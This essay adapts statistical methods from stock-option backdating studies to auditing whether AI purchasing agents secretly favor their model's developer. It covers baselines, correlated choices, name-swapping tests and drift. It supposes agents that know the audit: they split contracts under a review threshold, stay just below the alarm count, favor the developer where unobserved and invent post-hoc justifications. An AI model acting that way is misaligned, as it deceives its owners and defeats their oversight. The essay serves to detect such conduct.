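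A change in the reporting rules helps answer this objection. Executives often used to report their options months after receiving them, but since August 29, 2002, they have had to do so within two business days, which leaves little room for hindsight. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared grants before and after that date. In the five trading days after a grant, large companies' shares had an average abnormal gain of 2.5 percent under the old rules and 0.6 percent under the new ones. The pattern disappeared when executives reported a grant within one day and was strongest when they took four days or more. A company that likes to grant options when its shares are cheap would do so however quickly it reports, so that preference can't easily explain the difference.

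Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, then estimated how common the practice was. Without manipulation, shares should do better in the month after a grant than in the month before it about half the time. Across 39,888 grants from 1996 to 2005, they did better 57 percent of the time. Suppose that companies manipulated a fraction m of the grants, that all of those came out favorably, and that half of the rest did too by luck. Then

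share favorable = m + (1 − m)/2

so m is twice the favorable share minus one, or about 14 percent. (The unrounded figure is 13.6 percent.) Heron and Lie checked the baseline by giving the same companies random grant dates, and 48 percent of those came out favorably. For grants that executives reported within a day, the estimate of m was only 0.3 percent.

### From the pattern to particular companies

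These estimates cover thousands of companies but do not identify which ones backdated. In their *Wall Street Journal* article *The Perfect Payday*, Forelle and Bandler (2006) calculated the odds for individual executives. At Affiliated Computer Services, all six of the chief executive's option grants from 1995 to 2002 were dated just before a rise in the share price. The newspaper put the odds of this happening by chance at about one in 300 billion.

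Odds that long can arise without any single grant being very unusual. The chance of hitting one of the three best trading days in a year is roughly one in 82, and six independent chances of one in 82 multiply to about one in 300 billion. The executive called it "blind luck", and a company spokeswoman said it granted options when there was a natural dip in the price. Forelle and Bandler cautioned that such odds do not prove wrongdoing. *Just Lucky?*, a paper that proposes a test for individual companies, reports a flaw in the newspaper's method that could distort the odds.

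Some companies confirmed backdating from their own records. Mercury Interactive, a software maker, found 49 cases in which the reported grant date differed from the date on which it appeared to have awarded the options. *Spotlight on Stock Options Backdating* lists the cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, including cases over grants at UnitedHealth, Brooks Automation and Comverse. Forelle and Bandler had calculated long odds for all three companies. Two former Comverse executives pleaded guilty to securities fraud. UnitedHealth's former chief executive settled for $468 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

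There are far fewer confirmed cases than the statistical estimates imply. Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2 percent of 7,774 companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated grants at some point. Bickley and Shorter (2008), in *Stock Options*, count about 200 that had come under federal investigation or had corrected their earnings. Heron and Lie expected most of the others to escape detection, because outsiders don't know how far back a company looked, and a careful company could choose the second-lowest price. Chittum (2009), in *WSJ Back to the Backdating Scandal*, reports that a later study flagged 141 companies as very likely backdaters, but only about fifty had previously been linked to the practice. The rest could be undiscovered backdaters or false alarms. Because investigators did not choose companies at random, their findings show that the method can lead to real cases, but not how often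 it flags innocent companies.

### Four hundred supplier choices

The same kind of test works for the importer. Suppose it makes 400 choices, each between equal offers from the developer of the agents' model and another supplier. Let q be the probability that a faithful organization picks the self-favoring option, which here is the developer's offer. An organization that favors the developer picks it with probability q + δ (delta). The departure δ can be a lean, drift or both.

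Suppose q is 0.5 and the agents picked the developer 228 times. Faithful agents would pick it 200 times on average, but the number would vary by chance. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically falls from the average, is

√(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10

The agents' total is 28 above the average, so

z = (228 − 200) / 10 = 2.8

Faithful agents would reach a z of 2.8 or more only about 0.3 percent of the time. In other words, the one-sided p-value is about 0.003. (It is one-sided because only an excess of self-favoring choices counts.)

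The best estimate of δ is 228/400 − 0.5, or 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 12. By Heron and Lie's formula, the owners would see this result if the agents had steered 56 choices to the developer and decided the other 344 by coin flip, though the owners couldn't tell from the totals which choices were steered.

Smaller departures take much more data to detect. With 400 choices, an auditor has a good chance of detecting a δ of 7 points. The auditor would need about 3,900 choices for an 80 percent chance of detecting a δ of 2 points.

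### One model making every choice

The calculation treats the 400 choices as independent, but the same model may have made all of them. Suppose they fall into 20 groups of 20, such as the purchases for one project, and that any two choices in a group have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The standard deviation grows by a factor of the square root of 2.9, or about 1.70, so z falls from 2.8 to about 1.64 and p rises from 0.003 to about 0.05. The 400 choices contain only as much information as 138 independent ones. If the agents had decided each group as a block, there would be only 20 independent decisions, and z would be about 0.6.

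An auditor can estimate the correlation between choices from how much the developer's share varies across groups. If the choices were independent, a group's share would typically be about 11 percentage points above or below the average. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 19 points. Adding more agents doesn't help if they run on the same model, and even agents on different models may share some errors.

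Published figures about AI agents can need the same correction. Ong and Vikati give a 95 percent range of 89 to 97 percent for how often Claude Code picks GitHub Actions, based on 162 answers. Those answers came from running five wordings of a request nine times each in each of four projects. Repeated answers to the same request are not independent evidence, so the true range is probably wider.

### A slightly wrong baseline

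An error in q can distort the result even more. The table shows how the result for the same 228 choices changes if the true q is slightly above 0.5.

| True q | Expected choices for the developer | z if choices are independent | z with groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 2.80 | 1.64 |
| 0.52 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| 0.55 | 220 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

At a q of 0.55, nothing is left to explain, because a faithful company would reach 228 or more about one time in five.

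It doesn't take much to move q that far. Suppose that in 40 of the 400 cases the developer's service was better in a way the written offers didn't show, perhaps because it worked more smoothly with the agents' model. Faithful agents would choose the developer in all 40 cases and in half of the other 360, for a total of 220.

More data can't fix a wrong baseline and can make its effects worse. If the true q were 0.52 and an auditor assumed 0.5, a perfectly faithful company with 40,000 choices would have a z of 8. This happens because chance variation shrinks relative to the total as the record grows, while the error in the baseline does not.

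An outside judge can help control for some of the differences in quality. Song and colleagues had a language model check each search result against the user's requirements, with web addresses and source names removed. The model agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another. For the importer, a purchasing expert could rate the offers without seeing the suppliers' names, and the auditor could then drop any pairs of offers that weren't rated equal. The expert can't judge what the offers leave out, such as how often a service fails.

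The auditor could also estimate q from how other buyers choose, as Catal and colleagues did with models that had no tie to the companies on offer. That estimate has its own chance error. If unaffiliated agents made 400 similar choices and split them evenly, z for the difference between them and the importer's agents would be about 2.0 instead of 2.8.

### Tossing a coin for the name

An auditor who can rerun the choices with a copy of the agents doesn't need to guess q. In a method suggested by Song and colleagues' relabeling experiment, the auditor tosses a coin for each pair of offers to decide which one carries the developer's name, then has the agents choose. If the name makes no difference to them, the offer they choose will carry it half the time, so the coin toss sets q at 0.5 even if one offer is much better than the other.

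Assigning the names at random also solves the problem of correlated decisions. Even if the agents decide a whole group of purchases in the same way, for instance by always taking the offer listed at the top, the coin tosses that assign the names are independent, so whether each chosen offer carries the developer's name is independent too. If the agents chose the developer's name 228 times out of 400 in this test, the z of 2.8 would need no correction for correlation, provided that each rerun started afresh.

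But the test detects only a preference for the developer's name, so it would miss agents that favored the developer because its documentation was easier for them to read. It also shows only how the agents choose in a rerun, and they might choose differently when spending the owners' money.

### Searching until something turns up

An auditor who finds nothing odd about computing could go on to freight, insurance, hiring and so on. If the importer is faithful in all of 20 unrelated categories and the auditor tests each at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

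1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0025 in at least one category. The 228 supplier choices have a p-value of 0.0026, so they would just miss this threshold.

Song and colleagues used a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5 percent. With 20 categories, it compares the smallest p with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075 and so on. It accepts every finding up to the last one below its limit. If the importer's hiring decisions had the second-smallest p, at 0.004, that would be below the limit of 0.005, and the method would accept both hiring and computing.

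They also had to allow for several comparisons coming from the same search request, so they repeatedly drew random samples of whole requests and recalculated the results each time. Even with these precautions, 110 of 144 combinations of a model and a frequently listed website showed a preference for or against the site. Chance alone would produce about seven at the 5 percent level. Their audit is a good model for the importer's, although its requests came mostly from existing benchmarks and not from a company's records.

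The same problem affects the odds for individual executives. Among 7,774 companies, about eight would show a one-in-a-thousand pattern by chance, which supports Comolli and colleagues' point that some very unlikely-looking patterns should be expected. But the number of companies searched doesn't explain the most extreme cases. Forelle and Bandler gave odds of one in nine million for the chief executive of Brooks Automation. Even in a search of 7,774 companies, the chance of finding a pattern that unusual at any of them would be only about one in 1,200.

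Fixing the categories in advance avoids most of this. If the owners decide in January to test computing contracts in December, they can use the ordinary 5 percent level for that one test.

### Deciding afterward what counts

Even within one category, somebody has to decide which choices were really gaps and which offers were equal. Suppose the importer's agents made 440 supplier choices and picked the developer in 228, for an unremarkable z of about 0.8. A suspicious auditor then excludes 40 contracts that went to other suppliers because those offers looked slightly better. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but the developer now has 228 of the remaining 400 contracts, and z is 2.8.

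The agents could do the same in reverse. Starting from 228 out of 400, they could find a reason why the developer deserved 40 of its contracts, which would leave 188 out of 360 and a z of about 0.8 again. An AI agent can write 40 plausible explanations in a few minutes, so explanations written after the event should carry little weight.

Choices can go missing from a sample when agents ask questions instead of deciding. Ong and Vikati could not identify a main product in 357 of Claude Code's responses, and in 57 percent of those the agent had asked a question or requested permission. If the importer's agents asked the owners about the doubtful contracts and decided the rest alone, the remaining choices would not represent how the agents would have decided all the contracts.

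The auditor should write down what counts as an equal offer before looking at the results, and have someone who doesn't know which supplier won apply the definition. The auditor should also report how many choices the definition excluded and who won those contracts.

### An organization that knows the test

Backdating remained common where companies could still get away with it. Heron and Lie estimated that, after the 2002 rule, companies manipulated 7 percent of unscheduled grants that they reported on time and 20 percent of those they reported late. (Both figures cover only options priced at the market price on the grant date.)

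AI agents that knew which decisions an auditor would examine could likewise behave well in those and favor the developer elsewhere. If the auditor checked only contracts above $10,000, the agents could split a large purchase into contracts below that amount. They could also stay just under the alarm threshold. A 5 percent test on 400 choices a year raises an alarm at 217 choices for the developer, so agents that stopped at 216 would pass every year.

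Testing the whole record as well as each year's decisions would eventually catch them. Ten years at 216 out of 400 comes to 2,160 out of 4,000, a z of about 5. The owners can also draw the sample at random after the agents have made their choices. They can still fix the categories in advance if they give the list to the auditor and keep it out of the systems that the agents can read.

### Lean or drift

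Outside judges, swapped names and categories fixed in advance all make it easier to tell whether the agents favor the developer, but they don't show when the agents started. A company that has picked the developer 57 percent of the time since its first day gets the same result as one that began doing so last month. Testing for drift therefore requires comparing the organization's decisions with its own earlier record.

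The table compares three companies that each made 400 choices a year, with q again assumed to be 0.5.

| Choices for the developer | z for year two against the baseline | z for the change between the years |
|---|---|---|
| 228, then 228 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 200, then 228 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 172, then 200 | 0 | 2.0 |

The company that stayed at 228 has a lean but no drift. The one that went from 172 to 200 looks neutral in its second year, but its conduct has changed as much as that of the company that went from 200 to 228. If its owners were happy with 172, perhaps because they wanted to depend less on the developer, the move to 200 is drift that a comparison with the baseline would miss.

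The z for a change is lower because chance affects both years. To get a z of 2.8 for a rise from 50 to 57 percent, the auditor would need about 800 choices in each year. In return, a constant error in q cancels out. (The earlier year should be one that the owners have reviewed, since a baseline that keeps moving can hide gradual drift.)

A change can still have an innocent cause, such as a string of outages at the other supplier. If the importer has kept a working copy of the old agents, the auditor can rule out many such causes by running the random-name test on both years' agents with the same offers and coin tosses, so that only the agents differ.

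The owners could also copy the natural experiment that the 2002 reporting rule created. They could pick half of the purchasing categories at random and require the agents to report every supplier choice in them the same day. If the developer's share then fell in those categories and stayed the same in the others, quality could not easily explain the difference, because the developer's service would be as good in one half as in the other. Like the backdating result, this would suggest that the agents had been making choices they would not make in full view. It would not show whether that behavior had developed over time or been there from the start.

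### What a positive result justifies

A p of 0.003 means that faithful agents would rarely produce such a result. It does not mean that the agents have a 99.7 percent chance of being unfaithful, because that chance also depends on how common it is for agents to favor the developer.

Suppose 1,000 companies each run the test on 400 independent choices, and 100 of them favor their developer by 7 percentage points. At the 5 percent level, the test would flag about 88 of those 100, along with about 45 of the 900 faithful companies, so a third of the flagged companies would be faithful. If auditors required a z of 2.8, the test would flag only two or three faithful companies, but it would miss half of those that favored their developer.

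The owners' response should therefore depend on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. Reviewing 30 randomly chosen contracts would do little harm, as would having the agents report every choice between equal offers. The owners can also fill the gap in their instructions by telling the agents to alternate between suppliers whose offers are equal. That instruction is easy to check and accuses nobody. If the developer still got 57 percent of the contracts afterward, the agents would be breaking a rule, and the owners would no longer need statistics to show it. Ending the contract with the developer, or suing it, would require stronger evidence.

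Even a sound result does not prove intent. The 7 points could come from an accidental habit learned in training, or from repeated misreading of the other supplier's quotations. Bickley and Shorter similarly note that the statistical studies of backdating don't prove that a particular official was responsible or even knew, and that some cases may have been sloppiness. The chip maker Broadcom paid $12 million to settle backdating charges in 2008, but the SEC dropped its case against four Broadcom officers in 2010, citing the court's rulings and comments.

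To find out why the agents chose as they did, an investigator would need records from the time of the choices, like the ones that let Mercury identify its 49 misdated grants. At the importer, the closest equivalents are the messages in which the agents gave their reasons for choosing a supplier. If the agents delete these messages after 30 days, an investigator who runs the test at the end of the year will find them missing for most of the 400 choices.
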